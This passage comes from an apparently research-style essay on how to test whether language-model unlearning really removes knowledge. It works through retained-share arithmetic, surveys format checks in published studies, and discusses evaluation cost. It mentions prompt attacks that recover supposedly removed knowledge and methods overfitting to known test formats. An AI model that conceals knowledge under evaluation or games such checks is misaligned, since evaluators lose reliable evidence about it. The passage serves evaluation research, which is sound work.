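Some of the 122 right answers by text could be lucky guesses. The control gets 80 of the same 190 questions right by text, so the retained share on these questions is (122 − 80) / (190 − 80), or 0.38. This is lower than the 0.52 in the matrix, partly because selecting questions that the base model got right counts its lucky guesses as knowledge. By letter, the control gets 62 right and the unlearned model 60, so no knowledge seems to remain in that format.

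From these numbers, the developer can claim at most something like this: "Unlearning lowered accuracy on lettered questions about 400 beekeeping facts to about the level of a model that never learned them, but the model kept about half of its advantage over that model in answer-text and true-false tests, and about a sixth in open-ended answers." The developer can't claim that the model has forgotten beekeeping.

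If every retained share had been close to zero, the developer could have reported finding no sign of the facts in any format tested. Two of those formats, true-false pairs and open-ended questions, would clearly count as unseen, but fill-in-the-blank sentences would not because they closely resemble ordinary text about bees. The developer still would not have known whether the facts were gone or a single disruption had hidden them in every format.

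### What researchers report now

Published evaluations rarely test the same facts in more than one format. Fan and colleagues list the question formats earlier work used to test forgetting for each of the twelve methods they study. Five methods had only multiple-choice tests and four had only open-ended ones. The other three had both, but on different benchmarks, so nobody could compare the formats on the same facts. All seven methods tested on WMDP had only multiple-choice results on that benchmark.

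More recent studies cover more formats, though each covers a different part of the matrix:

| Study | Format checks in the main results |
|---|---|
| *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* | Valid-letter rate, letter scoring, rewording |
| Ye and colleagues | Simple, fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and spelled-out answers |
| Fan and colleagues | Letter scoring and graded open-ended answers |
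| Gu and colleagues | Template changes, moving an "I don't know" option, refusals in open-ended questions |
| Hu and colleagues | Probability of the right answer and word overlap, with retrained controls |
| Shone and Dunlap | Letter scoring and answer-text scoring |

None of these main results covers more than three of the six checks, even counting partial versions. Gu and colleagues come closest, but most of their format tests measure abstention rather than surviving knowledge. Shone and Dunlap's study compares only two formats, but it uses known-before questions and covers 23 models, so it revealed a widespread problem with little effort. Downstream task awareness would also require testing whether a model gives practical help with cyberattacks, which the study didn't do.

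Researchers could combine some good practices that already exist in separate papers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* rescales some of its accuracies so that 25% becomes zero, which is the first half of calculating a retained share. Hu and colleagues include the controls, and Fan and colleagues report margins of error.

### Cost and overfitting

The full set of checks is expensive for a small research group, especially if the subject requires experts. The main expense is labor rather than running the model, because someone must rewrite hundreds of facts without introducing clues and check the automatic grading, which was unreliable in Gupta and colleagues' study.

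A smaller set would still catch many of the known failures. For a claim about WMDP biology, it could consist of:

- the valid-letter rate and the number of times the model chooses each letter
- answer-text scoring on the 1,076 questions that O'Brien and colleagues have already prepared for it
- open-ended answers to 200 questions, with a person checking 50 of the grades

The developer would also run all three checks on the base model and report results separately for the questions it answered correctly. With 200 questions, the standard error of the open-ended score is at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large leak. These checks would have exposed LLMU's missing letters, the 14 models that still favour the right answer text, and the right answers that Fan and colleagues' RMU model wrote. They would have missed ELM's recovery after an irrelevant passage, so a developer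 with time for one more check should add a test with such a passage.

Unlearning methods could overfit to a standard list of formats, and this problem is harder to deal with. Feng and colleagues cite work by Thaker and colleagues showing that these methods tend to overfit to narrowly defined forget and retain sets. Once developers know that a claim requires answer-text scoring, they will look at that score while tuning their methods, and some will train on it directly.

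The unseen format offers some protection if the developer doesn't choose it. Another group could pick a format after the model is final, write the questions privately and publish them with the result. Each format works only once for a given developer because its results will influence the next model, so the group would need to keep creating new formats.
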